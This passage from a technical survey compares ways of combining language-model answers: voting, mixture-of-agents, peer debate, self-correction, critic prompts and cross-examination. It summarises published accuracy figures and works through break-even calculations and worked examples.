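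Shared errors also distort a vote when one family of models supplies most of the voters. *Hidden Clones* (2026), a study of models that interpret both images and text, points out that a large family whose members err together casts one vote per member but adds only about as much information as one independent voter. Giving each family a single vote can correct this if the families differ in size and each is right more than half the time.

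### Mixing models or repeating the best one

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes a strong case for combining answers from different models. Several models answer independently, the models in the next layer read all of those answers and write new ones, and a final model, the *aggregator*, merges the results into one reply. With six open models and three layers, the system scored 65.1 per cent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 judge compares replies with GPT-4's own. GPT-4o, the best single model in the comparison, scored 57.5 per cent. In a two-layer version, six different models scored 61.3 per cent and six samples from one model scored 56.7 per cent, which Wang and colleagues took as evidence that using different models improves the result.

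Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, reran the comparison with six samples from WizardLM-2-8x22B, the strongest of the six models. This version, Self-MoA, scored 65.7 per cent, and the mixture scored 59.1. They suspected that the earlier experiment had sampled a weaker model repeatedly, and the figures that Wang and colleagues published support them. When Qwen1.5-110B supplied the answers, the score was 56.7, exactly the one-model result in the earlier experiment. When WizardLM supplied them, the score was 63.8, above the mixture's 61.3. The two papers therefore conflict less than their titles suggest, because a mixture beat repeated samples of a middling model but lost to repeated samples of the best one.

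Adding weaker models to a vote can make it less accurate than the best model alone. Suppose one model is right 90 per cent of the time, two others are each right 70 per cent of the time, and all their errors are independent. Their majority is then right 86.8 per cent of the time. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models, and on a hard set of exam questions a trio's vote scored on average 10 points below its best member. Li and colleagues estimated how the members' average accuracy and the variety of their answers affected the result, using about 70 mixtures on each of three benchmarks. Increasing either one improved the result, but accuracy had the larger effect on every benchmark, 1.4 times as large on general knowledge and 3.2 times as large on code.

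Among models of similar accuracy, a mixture has a better chance, though the evidence is uneven.

- Chen compared three-answer votes within a group of six models that were right on 74 to 86.5 per cent of questions. Votes across models beat repeated samples of the best one by 2.7 points on average. On competition mathematics the lead was 2.0 points and not statistically significant.
- Li and colleagues combined two small models that scored within a quarter of a point of each other on general knowledge. The mixture reached 70.7 per cent, between the 69.0 and 71.3 that repeated samples of each model reached.
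- Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixtures of five comparable models had 6.6 per cent less error than those models' own teams. None of the 4,928 mixtures they tested was significantly better than a team made up of the most accurate model.

The choice between sampling one model repeatedly and mixing several depends on how far the best model leads and how much its errors overlap with those of the others. If one model is clearly ahead, repeated samples from it are the safer choice. Otherwise a mixture may score a few points higher, but only a test on the builder's own questions can confirm this. When models have different specialities, sending each question to the right one can work better. Li and colleagues built a task from general knowledge, code and mathematics, with one specialist model for each. The best mixture scored 60.0 per cent, repeated samples of the best all-round model 59.7,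 and repeated samples of the right specialist 62.7. The last figure assumes that the type of each question is known.

### Different tools and sources

Generators can also consult different sources. If one searches a database of statutes and another searches court decisions, a gap in the training data that both share need not lead them to the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes from its failed vote that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding answers in sources. However, a poor source can make its generator less accurate, just as a poor prompt can.

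There is little direct evidence on whether giving generators different tools helps. Every attempt in Nitarach's system could already run Python code, and one variant told all eight attempts to start with code. It solved 41 problems in its first run, which made it look like the best change tested, but 38 and 34 in two repeats. This variant changed how every attempt used the same tool, so it did not test giving different tools to different generators.

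### Measuring coverage and shared errors

A builder can measure all this before writing any critic prompts by collecting a few hundred questions with known answers, similar to those the system will face, and sampling several independent answers to each from every model under consideration. The grading also needs to be checked. Chen's first grading script looked for the first letter of the reply and misstated one model's accuracy by 26 points.

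The most useful figures are the accuracy of the best single model, the accuracy of the vote, and coverage. Coverage minus the best model's accuracy is the most that any rule for picking among the answers can add. For Chen's 67 models on competition mathematics, this was 94.8 − 83.6 = 11.2 points. That estimate is less precise than it looks, because it rests on only 17 joint failures. The 95 per cent interval for the joint failure rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, so the possible gain could be anywhere from 8.3 to 13.4 points, even if the best model's accuracy is exact. If the top of that range would not justify the cost of the extra calls, the builder can stop there.

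Correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together, so they cannot replace a count of joint failures. Suppose three models each miss 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and each pair shares nine misses, as independence predicts. If no question has all three models wrong, coverage (the share of questions that at least one model answers correctly) is 100 per cent, and a majority vote is right on 73 questions. If all three models miss the same nine questions, coverage is 91 per cent, but the vote is right on 91 questions because no other question has more than one model wrong.

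Pairwise measures still help in choosing which models to combine. Goel and colleagues' measure, in its version for models that reveal no probabilities, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of questions on which two models choose the same option. Chance agreement is the share expected from independent models of the same accuracy. For two models that are each right on 70 per cent of four-option questions, it is 0.7 × 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.3)/3 = 0.52. If they actually agree on 76 per cent, κ is (0.76 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.5. A κ of zero means the models agree no more often than chance, so among equally accurate models to pair with, the one with the lowest κ is the most promising.

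The questions that every model missed are worth reading one by one, because the answer key may be wrong for some of them. An audit by Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 per cent of their questions as possibly having this problem. Where the key is right, selecting better from the same answers cannot help, so the builder needs a stronger model, a new source, or a critic that can write its own answer.

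## Letting the models read and revise each other's answers

After the generators answer separately, a system can let them read one another's answers and revise their own. If they only count how many generators gave each answer, gains and losses cancel out on average (the martingale result), so any improvement has to come from reading one another's reasons.

### The original procedure

In 2023, Du and colleagues ran peer debates among copies of one model. The system pasted the other copies' full responses into each copy's next prompt and asked for an updated answer. After a few rounds of this, the copies had usually agreed on an answer.

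In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model calculated the total as 175 + 140 + 280 = 595 gems, while another guessed 225. After reading the correct working, the second copy changed the number of rubies to 140 but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. It reached 595 in the next round.

With three copies of the ChatGPT model of the time and two rounds, debate scored 81.8 per cent on arithmetic, compared with 67.0 for a single answer and 69.0 for a majority vote. On school mathematics, debate scored 85.0, a single answer 77.0 and the vote 81.0. Debate's four-point lead over the vote is about as large as the reported margins of error (3.5 points for debate, 3.9 for the vote), and the debates used at least twice as many model calls. On general exam questions, debate scored 71.1 per cent and a single answer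 63.9, with no majority vote for comparison.

The copies agreed quickly when the revision prompt asked for an update "based off" the other opinions, but kept their own solutions for longer when it offered those opinions as "additional advice". Du and colleagues found that the longer debates gave better final answers. They described the copies as rather agreeable, and suggested that this might come from training models to follow instructions or to earn good human ratings.

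### Assigned opposition

In *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) have one debater give an answer. They tell its opponent in the prompt that it disagrees, and ask for its reasons and its own answer. After each round, a judge ends the debate if it decides that the right solution has appeared. If the debate reaches its round limit, the judge extracts an answer from the whole transcript. This method belongs with peer debate even though it uses a judge, because its purpose is to produce a better answer.

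The main test used 200 arithmetic puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a circle rolls once around a circle with three times its radius, and the question is how many times it turns. The correct answer is four rather than the tempting three, because the trip around the larger circle adds a turn. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 26.0 per cent of the puzzles with a single answer, 27.5 after reviewing its own answer, 29.5 with self-consistency and 37.0 with debate. GPT-4 solved 51.0 per cent without debate. The experiments ran at a temperature of zero. If that setting also applied to self-consistency, the method would have had little chance to help.

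An assigned opponent is most useful when the first answer is probably wrong, as it was for these puzzles. When the first answer is usually right, the same prompt makes the opponent argue against a correct answer most of the time. Liang and colleagues found that a moderate level of opposition worked best. They also found that the judge favoured the debater running on the same model as the judge.

### What to show, to whom, and for how long

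A system can show each model its peers' answers alone, their reasoning, or a measure of their confidence. A model that sees only "£96" as a peer's answer to the coat problem has nothing to check, but if it also sees the multiplication, it can look for the mistake. Sharing reasoning gives the models much more to read, however. If each of N generators reads K peers, the system delivers N × K messages in every round, so ten generators that all read one another receive 90 in total. In *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026), ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B read 15,812 tokens per mathematics question when they debated and 3,060 when they revised alone, although they wrote about the same amount in both cases.

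A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to which peer to trust. Qwen's average stated confidence after debate was 97.9 per cent, but only 56.1 per cent of its answers were right, and its confidence was only 2.4 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna listed peers from most to least confident and found that copies tended to favour the peer at the top.

Confidence calculated from the model's own word probabilities does little better. *Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models in debates among four copies of the same model. Adding these confidence scores to the messages changed average accuracy over six sets of questions by between −1.4 and +1.1 points, depending on the model. Discarding the less confident half of the messages lowered the average for three of the four models, including a drop of 7.5 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

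Limiting how many peers' answers each model reads saves tokens but doesn't prevent conformity. When Bertalanič and Fortuna cut the number of visible peers from nine to two, Qwen copies still gave the previous round's majority answer 69.4 per cent of the time on mathematics, compared with 73.4 per cent when they saw nine. In *Hear Both Sides*, ordinary debates with fewer connections did as well as or better than fully connected ones for three of the four models. But the difference was often small, and even votes taken without any exchange varied by up to 2.5 points between the two sets of runs.

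The last choice is when to stop. Du and colleagues reported further gains from more rounds, but in *Hear Both Sides* most of the gains came in the early rounds and performance then levelled off. Stopping as soon as all the copies agree saves computation, but agreement is a poor sign of accuracy. In Qwen debates on exam questions, an average of 90.1 per cent of copies gave the same answer at the end, but the majority answer was right on 60.7 per cent of the questions.

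### Revising together and revising alone

Revising can improve an answer even if the model reads nothing new, so a fair test of debate needs a control in which models revise alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna included this control in an experiment where ten copies of a model answered each question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning. In the solitary condition, each copy received the same revision prompt with only its own previous answer. A third condition replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the tokens used per question.

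| Questions and model | Single answer | Debate | Unrelated text | Solitary revision | Tokens, debate | Tokens, solitary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 | 5,396 |
| Mathematics, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 | 10,707 |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 | 5,335 |
| Exams, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 | 6,170 |
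| Exams, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 | 12,831 |
| Exams, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 | 7,009 |

Solitary revision beat debate in every row and used between a third and a half as much compute. The most reliable row is Qwen on mathematics, with 1,017 questions. The others use 100 questions, three times each, so gaps of two or three points could easily be chance. Ministral's collapse on mathematics is the hardest result to interpret, because reading peers made its responses longer and a limit of 350 tokens could cut them off before the final answer. A similar limit ruined most of its exam answers in a pilot, after which Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit for exams but not for mathematics.

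In mathematics, revision also greatly increased the share of questions on which at least one of Qwen's ten answers was right. This share was 39.7 per cent for the first answers, 70.3 per cent after two solitary revisions and 64.5 per cent after debate, so reading peers' answers reduced the gain. The rise is surprising because earlier debates almost never found an answer that nobody had proposed. A likely explanation is that the prompt for the first answer allowed at most four lines of working, and revision gave the copies more room to calculate.

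Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured how often a right answer became wrong from one round to the next, and the reverse. For Qwen on exam questions, 12.9 per cent of right answers were lost and 18.9 per cent of wrong ones repaired. They call this a constructive exchange and blame the final vote for the poor result. But the two rates apply to groups of different sizes. If a share p of answers is right, a round changes that share by

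(1 − p) × repair rate − p × loss rate,

which is positive only while p is below repair rate / (repair rate + loss rate). For Qwen that limit is 59 per cent. With 60 right answers out of 100, a round loses 7.7 and repairs 7.6, so the exchange itself had stopped helping before anyone counted votes.

### Experts who lose the argument

Debates among copies of one model cannot show whether a team recognises its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four models of different strengths, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The members stated their opinions, discussed the question for four rounds without assigned roles, and then voted. On five benchmarks, with 100 questions from each, teams scored below their best member by 6.3 to 41.1 per cent of that member's score.

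The teams might have failed to identify the expert, or failed to follow the expert once they knew. To separate the two, Pappu and colleagues compared teams told nothing about expertise, teams told which member was the expert, and the expert working alone. In one task, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a yacht fire, and one member received the Coast Guard's reasoning about every item. Telling the team who that member was helped only modestly, and the team still did much worse than the expert alone. On the benchmarks, the expert was whichever model did best on the given question, so naming it gave the team a stronger hint than any real system could supply.

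In the transcripts, members appear to compromise between the expert's answer and their own. If the expert correctly ranks an item first and the others rank it ninth, a team that settles on fifth has moved four places towards the expert but is still four places off. Multiple-choice questions don't allow this kind of compromise, but an expert who persuades nobody loses the vote three to one. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams. Compromising also limited the damage when Pappu and colleagues told one member to sabotage the group. A system that makes every generator defer to the most assertive expert would lose that protection.

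### Loss of variety

When generators converge, the system loses alternatives as well as right answers, and in creative work losing alternatives matters even if every draft is good. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) repeatedly gave the same creative prompts to teams of five copies of a model. Each team debated for two rounds before a judge running on the same model picked one text. The researchers then rated the variety of five final texts from separate debates on a scale from 1 (identical) to 5 (entirely distinct).

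For scientific ideas from Qwen3-8B, debate raised the average quality score from 66.5 to 74.0 and lowered variety from 2.54 to 2.47. Variety fell in all eight combinations of model and task, mostly by small amounts. When the judge picked from five drafts written without any exchange, variety was 2.58 and quality rose only to 67.2. So most of the quality gain, and the loss of variety, came from the exchange rather than the final choice. Another model graded quality, and its grades matched the majority of human raters in 81 per cent of sampled comparisons.

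Giving the copies different expert personas made their first drafts more varied, but the drafts then converged about as fast as before. It worked better to give each copy a way of thinking, such as logical analysis or analogy, that the prompt repeated every round, and to show it only the two drafts most unlike its own. Variety for the same task rose to 3.04, though quality was 2.5 points lower than in ordinary debate. On most other tasks, quality barely changed. In a separate comparison that kept the ways of thinking fixed, variety was 2.75 when each copy read the two most similar drafts and 2.88 when it read two random ones, so the choice of drafts explains only part of the gain.

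### Keeping dissenting messages

For questions with right answers, *Hear Both Sides* proposes a similar remedy. After each round, a filter model reads all the responses and the majority's answer, then selects the responses that differ most from one another and from the majority. The generators receive those responses unchanged, along with the last vote and a confidence score for each response. If two generators answer A and one answers B, the two that answered A see only the argument for B, while the one that answered B sees everything.

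The table compares average accuracy over six sets of questions, in per cent, for four generators.

| Model | Vote on first answers | Ordinary debate | Debate with dissent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 55.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61.4 | 54.3 | 64.0 |
| Falcon3-7B | 73.3 | 72.2 | 74.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.5 | 68.9 | 71.1 |

The remedy beat ordinary debate for every model, and it beat a plain vote by 1.1 to 5.9 points. The lead over the vote is probably overstated, because Nguyen and colleagues report the better of two rounds for each debate, and a builder cannot know in advance which round that will be. The debates also used several times as many calls as the vote.

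Dissent explains only part of the improvement. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3 per cent and keeping the most dissimilar answers scored 79.7. But a filter that kept *similar* answers scored 73.0, so most of the gain came from something else, perhaps shorter prompts or the added information about votes and confidence. With four copies of the smallest model, the filter removed fewer than one message in ten.

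Passing on the original text seems to matter. When the filter model wrote out the chosen messages itself instead of listing their numbers, accuracy on arithmetic fell from 74.7 to 57.0 per cent with the smallest model and from 79.7 to 74.0 per cent with Qwen2.5-3B.

The design is also risky on easy questions. If the majority is right, the models in it may read only arguments for wrong answers, which could raise the damage rate enough to cancel the gain from recovering correct minority answers.

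### Models that conform and models that hardly move

Qian reports what looks like the opposite problem, with models rarely changing their choices. In the opinion debates described earlier, more than 90 per cent of final choices matched the initial ones, and instructions about tone changed what the models said far more than what they chose. The models strongly agreed with 71 to 96 per cent of the messages they answered when prompted to find common ground, but with only 10 to 19 per cent when prompted to stress-test each position. Yet in debates between two models, they changed option in only 4 to 5 per cent of turns.

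Forcing disagreement had just as little effect. Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose its partner's central conclusion. The partner changed its option in 7.7 per cent of cases, compared with 6.4 per cent in debates without this instruction. This need not contradict the gain that Liang and colleagues found from assigned opposition, because their opponent had to give its own answer, and the judge could choose that answer even if the other debater never changed position.

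The experiment used opinion questions, which have no right answers, so it cannot show whether debate improves accuracy or whether these models would abandon a wrong arithmetic answer more readily than an opinion. It does show that polite agreement in a transcript is poor evidence that a model has changed its answer, so recording each generator's answer after every turn is more reliable than judging from its tone.

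The conflict with the studies of conformity is smaller than it appears, because those studies measure something different. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that Qwen copies gave the previous majority's answer 85.5 per cent of the time on exam questions, but many of those copies must already have held that answer. About 60 per cent of answers were right, and 12.9 per cent of those became wrong in a round, so fewer than half of the copies can have changed their answer. Following the majority is also the correct choice when its answer is right.

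Qian's low figure includes many turns in which there was nothing to dispute. Qian's counts imply that after a partner pushed back, models changed their chosen option about 22 per cent of the time when the two were from the same family or were copies of one model, and about 11 per cent when they came from different developers. When a model then agreed strongly with the objection, it switched in 55 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the pairing, though each of these figures is based on 20 turns or fewer.

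The remaining difference has several possible causes. Qian used recent models that reason at length before replying, paired each with one partner, and gave them questions on which they soon settled on an option. Bertalanič and Fortuna used small models on problems they often got wrong, and showed each copy the answers of up to nine others at once. No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time.

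Agreeableness and stubbornness can each keep a correct minority from prevailing. In Pappu and colleagues' teams, the expert's answer loses out if the expert drifts towards the others or if they don't move far enough towards the expert. Making generators more stubborn or more agreeable therefore addresses only one of these failures.

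## Prompting a model to criticise or cross-examine an answer

In a peer debate, each model defends or abandons its own answer as it reads the others. A system can instead prompt a model only to look for errors in one answer. Any capable model can attempt this without special training, but the prompt adds no new information about the question. In the simplest case, called *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews and rewrites its own answer without outside help.

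### Self-correction and knowing when to stop

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write a draft, write feedback on it and then rewrite it, for up to four rounds. With GPT-4, the refined version won 74.6 per cent of comparisons between dialogue replies, and the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 per cent. Accuracy on school mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1 per cent. The weak point there was the feedback, as ChatGPT's feedback on 94 per cent of the mathematics answers was that everything looked good. When an outside source flagged the wrong answers, the gain rose to more than five percentage points.

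Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that earlier reports of successful self-correction had relied on the answer key. The system checked the key after each attempt and stopped once the answer was right, so it could never change a right answer to a wrong one. They ran the procedure with and without the key, for up to two rounds. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

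| Model and questions | First answer | Revised, stopping by the answer key | Revised twice, no key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The common-sense questions were multiple choice, so each answer marked wrong against the key also ruled out an option. Without the key, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in this set often look relevant, and that asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards one of them.

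A poor first prompt can also make self-correction look useful. In one *Self-Refine* task, the model had to write a sentence containing a long list of given concepts, and feedback raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0 per cent. When Huang and colleagues put fuller instructions into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 per cent and self-correction lowered this to 75.1. The restrictive first prompt in Bertalanič and Fortuna's test of solitary revision may also have made self-correction look useful.

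### Self-correction in newer models

Recent results depend heavily on whether the model can check the answer. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on several kinds of task. One was satisfiability (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. The table compares SAT with multiple-choice questions from BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, give the share of wrong answers that revision corrected and the share of right answers that it made wrong. All figures are per cent.

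| Task and model | First answer | Revised | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Mistral Large | 34.6 | 65.0 | 50 | 6 |
| SAT, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 93.6 | 74 | 0 |
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| BBEH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 34.5 | 20 | 38 |
| BBEH, Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0 | 85.1 | 25 | 3 |
| Last Exam, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.0 | 13.5 | 12 | 77 |
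| Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.2 | 35.4 | 16 | 27 |

None of the four changes outside SAT was statistically significant. Haiku lost 77 per cent of its right answers on the exam, but many of those were probably lucky guesses, and guessing again at random among five options would lose 80 per cent of such answers. Self-correction helped more on the parts of BBEH where other models rated the answers as easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65). Revision used two or three calls and the first answer only one, so the comparison does not show that revision is the best use of the extra calls.

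A strong model has few errors to fix, so revision can lower its accuracy even if it spoils only a small share of the right answers. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, examined 29 open models and found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 settings on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and in 10 of 28 on school mathematics. Phi-4-reasoning-plus first answered 1,220 of 1,319 mathematics problems correctly. Revision then fixed 27.3 per cent of its wrong answers (27 of 99) and spoiled 2.5 per cent of its right ones (31 of 1,220). By the break-even formula given earlier for debate, revision at those rates raises accuracy only for a model that starts below 91.5 per cent, and this one started at 92.5. A limit on reasoning length cut off about half of its first attempts, so an unrestricted run might give a different result.

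Weak models can improve a great deal even while losing many of their right answers. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on the same problems, although it lost 19.1 per cent of its right answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) compared many self-correction methods and found that, for models trained to reason at length, they brought limited improvement and took a lot of time. A plausible reason is that such models already correct themselves before answering, as Stav and colleagues also suggest.

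### Which model should review the answer

A model can review an answer in the conversation that produced it, or a fresh call to the same model can review it without that conversation, or a different model can do so. There is some reason to expect a fresh call to help. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the model's own reply or in the user's message. The *blind spot* is

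1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message).

The blind spot is the relative fall in a model's accuracy when a mistake appears to be its own rather than the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80 per cent of the time after a user's mistake, but 28 per cent of the time after what appears to be its own, has a blind spot of 65 per cent. The average over 14 models without long reasoning was 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, which suggests that the models could often correct these errors but did not begin to do so without a prompt.

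However, the experimenter chose the errors in Tsui's main tests, including "1 + 1 = 3". When Tsui moved errors that models had made themselves into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. A fresh call therefore removes one obstacle, but models still seem to miss most of their own natural errors.

A test on longer work also found little advantage in using a fresh call. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. A fresh call that saw only the finished work found 27.1 per cent of the planted errors, and a review in the original conversation found 28.3 per cent. The fresh call was more precise, with 31.5 per cent of its findings matching a planted error, compared with 26.2 per cent. The difference on a score combining both measures was not significant.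 However, Song excluded one of the three runs of same-conversation review because its records were unreliable, and including it would have made the fresh call significantly better, so the experiment leaves this comparison open. Reviewing a second time in the same conversation was clearly worse than using a fresh call.

Song's follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), added reviewers from other developers. GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than the fresh Claude call, but it found partly different errors. Both reviewers found 41.2 per cent of the errors that at least one of them found. One review from each model together caught 56.7 per cent of the planted errors, compared with 42.7 per cent for two fresh Claude reviews. Two GPT-5.4 reviews did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from combining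 different models. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

The critic's strength matters even more in mathematics. In *AgentV-RL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave one generator feedback from several models. One round of feedback from Llama-3.1-8B raised its accuracy on a set of competition problems from 47.0 to 54.6 per cent, while one round from the reasoning model DS-Distill-14B raised it from 47.0 to 83.0 per cent. A strong critic may have solved the problem and revealed the answer, in which case the builder could use the critic as the generator. Further rounds helped less, and in the third round with DS-Distill-14B, revision spoiled more answers (3.8 per cent) than it repaired (2.2 per cent).

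On this evidence, a fresh call is a sensible default because it is cheap and keeps the prompt short. A different model is worth paying for if it is at least about as capable as the generator.

### What a critique should contain

A useful critique identifies where the answer goes wrong, explains why, and describes a check that someone else can run. In the coat problem, where the answer given was £96, the error is in cancelling the two percentages, because the 20 per cent fall applies to the raised price, which is larger. The check is to multiply 96 by 1.2 and then by 0.8, and compare the result with 96. A judge can then decide whether the answer is wrong without trusting the critic. If the critique said only "The reasoning about percentages seems doubtful", the judge would still have to work out whether the answer was right.

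Madaan and colleagues tested part of this advice by comparing specific feedback, which identified particular phrases and proposed a concrete change, with general remarks such as a request to make the code more efficient. When rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, models scored 43.2 per cent with specific feedback, 31.2 with general feedback and zero with none. The scores for speeding up programs were much closer, at 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 respectively. Specific feedback can still be wrong, so it needs to be checked.

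Asking the critic to quote the faulty passage exactly also helps, because software can then discard any critique whose quotation does not appear in the answer. The prompt should allow "no error found" as a complete response, since otherwise a critic that finds no error must still report one.

Tools make a critique more useful when they supply evidence the model did not already have. A failed unit test or a calculation run as code provides some of the evidence that the answer key provided for Huang and colleagues. A database or search engine can do the same for a factual claim if the source is reliable and the critic reads the right passage. The tool only tests what the critic asks it to, so a program that correctly computes the wrong quantity can seem to support a wrong answer.

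Zhang and colleagues built a critic around such checks. One call divides a solution into steps and tests whether each follows from the last, and it can run Python code. Another works backward from the final answer, checking whether it meets every condition in the problem. For the coat, the backward check would start from £96 as the original price and fail to arrive at £96. The critic beat the plain model without the code tool and did better with it, and the best version also had special training. The two checks together used 8,349 tokens and took 323 seconds per solution, compared with 2,560 tokens and 119 seconds for an ordinary review.

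### Cross-examination

Short factual claims come with no reasoning to inspect, so a critic has to ask questions to get more material. In *LM vs LM*, Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023) have a critic, called the examiner, question the generator about its claim. They reasoned that a false claim is likely to conflict with other statements the same model would make.

The system first gives the examiner the claim and prompts it for questions that would test the claim. It puts these questions to the generator, which can be the same model, and returns the replies. The examiner then decides whether it has follow-up questions, and the exchange continues until it has none or five turns have passed. The examiner must then label the claim correct or incorrect. The system treats any other verdict, which occurred in 9 to 15 per cent of examinations, as a rejection.

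Suppose a generator claims that Maria Holt designed the Varn Bridge (both are invented). The examiner asks when the bridge opened and when Holt was born, and the generator answers 1871 and 1866. The examiner then asks how old Holt was when the bridge opened. The generator answers that she was five, and the examiner rejects the claim. The contradiction proves that at least one of the generator's statements is false, but not which one. If Holt did design the bridge and the generator got her birth year wrong, the examiner has rejected a true claim.

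Now suppose the bridge really opened in 1881, but the generator learned 1871 from a popular guidebook. The examiner asks when work began, how long construction took and who was mayor at the opening. The generator answers 1868, three years, and the name of a man who held office from 1869 to 1874. These answers are consistent with each other, so the examiner accepts the claim. More questions of this kind would only produce more answers that fit the wrong date, whereas a newspaper from 1881 would reveal the error.

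Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the generator had also given a false answer during questioning. One generator claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices (it has six), and repeated the number when questioned. The generator also gave false answers in about 45 per cent of the cases where the examiner rejected a true claim.

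The main tests used up to 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. The table gives the results, in per cent, when GPT-3 examined its own claims once. *Precision* is the share of rejected claims that were wrong, and *recall* is the share of wrong claims that the examiner rejected. The last column can be calculated from the other three.

| Question set | Claims that were right | Precision | Recall | Right claims rejected |
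|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 79.8 | 78.8 | 69.9 | 5 |
| TriviaQA | 74.2 | 81.6 | 64.6 | 5 |
| Natural Questions | 50.1 | 70.5 | 66.6 | 28 |
| PopQA | 43.9 | 75.5 | 69.1 | 29 |

Just asking GPT-3 whether it was sure had similar precision but caught only 18 to 23 per cent of the wrong claims. Running the examination three times and taking the majority verdict raised recall to between 71 and 78 per cent, with precision between 79 and 83 per cent.

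Cohen and colleagues credit the follow-up questions with much of the success, because removing them lowered the combined score on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3. But the 78.0 came from three examinations, and a single examination with follow-ups scored 68.5. If the version without follow-ups was also a single run, they made almost no difference on Natural Questions. On PopQA, the same comparison gives a drop of 3.9 points. All these models are several generations old, so we can infer little from these figures about how well a current model would examine another.

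### Objections to right answers

GPT-3's precision was almost the same on LAMA and PopQA, but it rejected about six times as large a share of the correct claims on PopQA. Precision doesn't show this difference because it also depends on how many claims were wrong to begin with. On hard questions, where many claims are wrong, precision can be fairly high even if the critic often rejects correct answers.

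The prompt may encourage such objections. GPT-3 was told to ask questions that would prove the claim wrong. Zhang tested the effect of prompts more directly by giving 11 models the same first answers on BoolQ with five different instructions for reviewing them. All five instructions lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least, and the more forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones. A model can also revise routinely. When Stav and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to reconsider its play in the word game Codenames, it changed its clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell.

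No single wording is safe for every task. When Huang and colleagues asked Llama-2 to report any serious problems with its answer, its accuracy on mathematics questions fell from 62.0 to 43.5 per cent, while asking it to verify the answer lowered accuracy only to 58.0 per cent. On common-sense questions, the request to verify did more harm, lowering accuracy from 64.0 to 24.0 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for the request to report problems.

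These results count changed answers, which miss any invented objection that the generator ignored. Counts of unconfirmed findings have the opposite problem. Song's fresh calls reported an average of 4.5 faults in each piece of work, of which 3.1 matched no planted error, but some of those may have been real faults that nobody planted. A cleaner measure is to show the critic answers already known to be right and record

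invented-objection rate = right answers the critic objects to / right answers shown.

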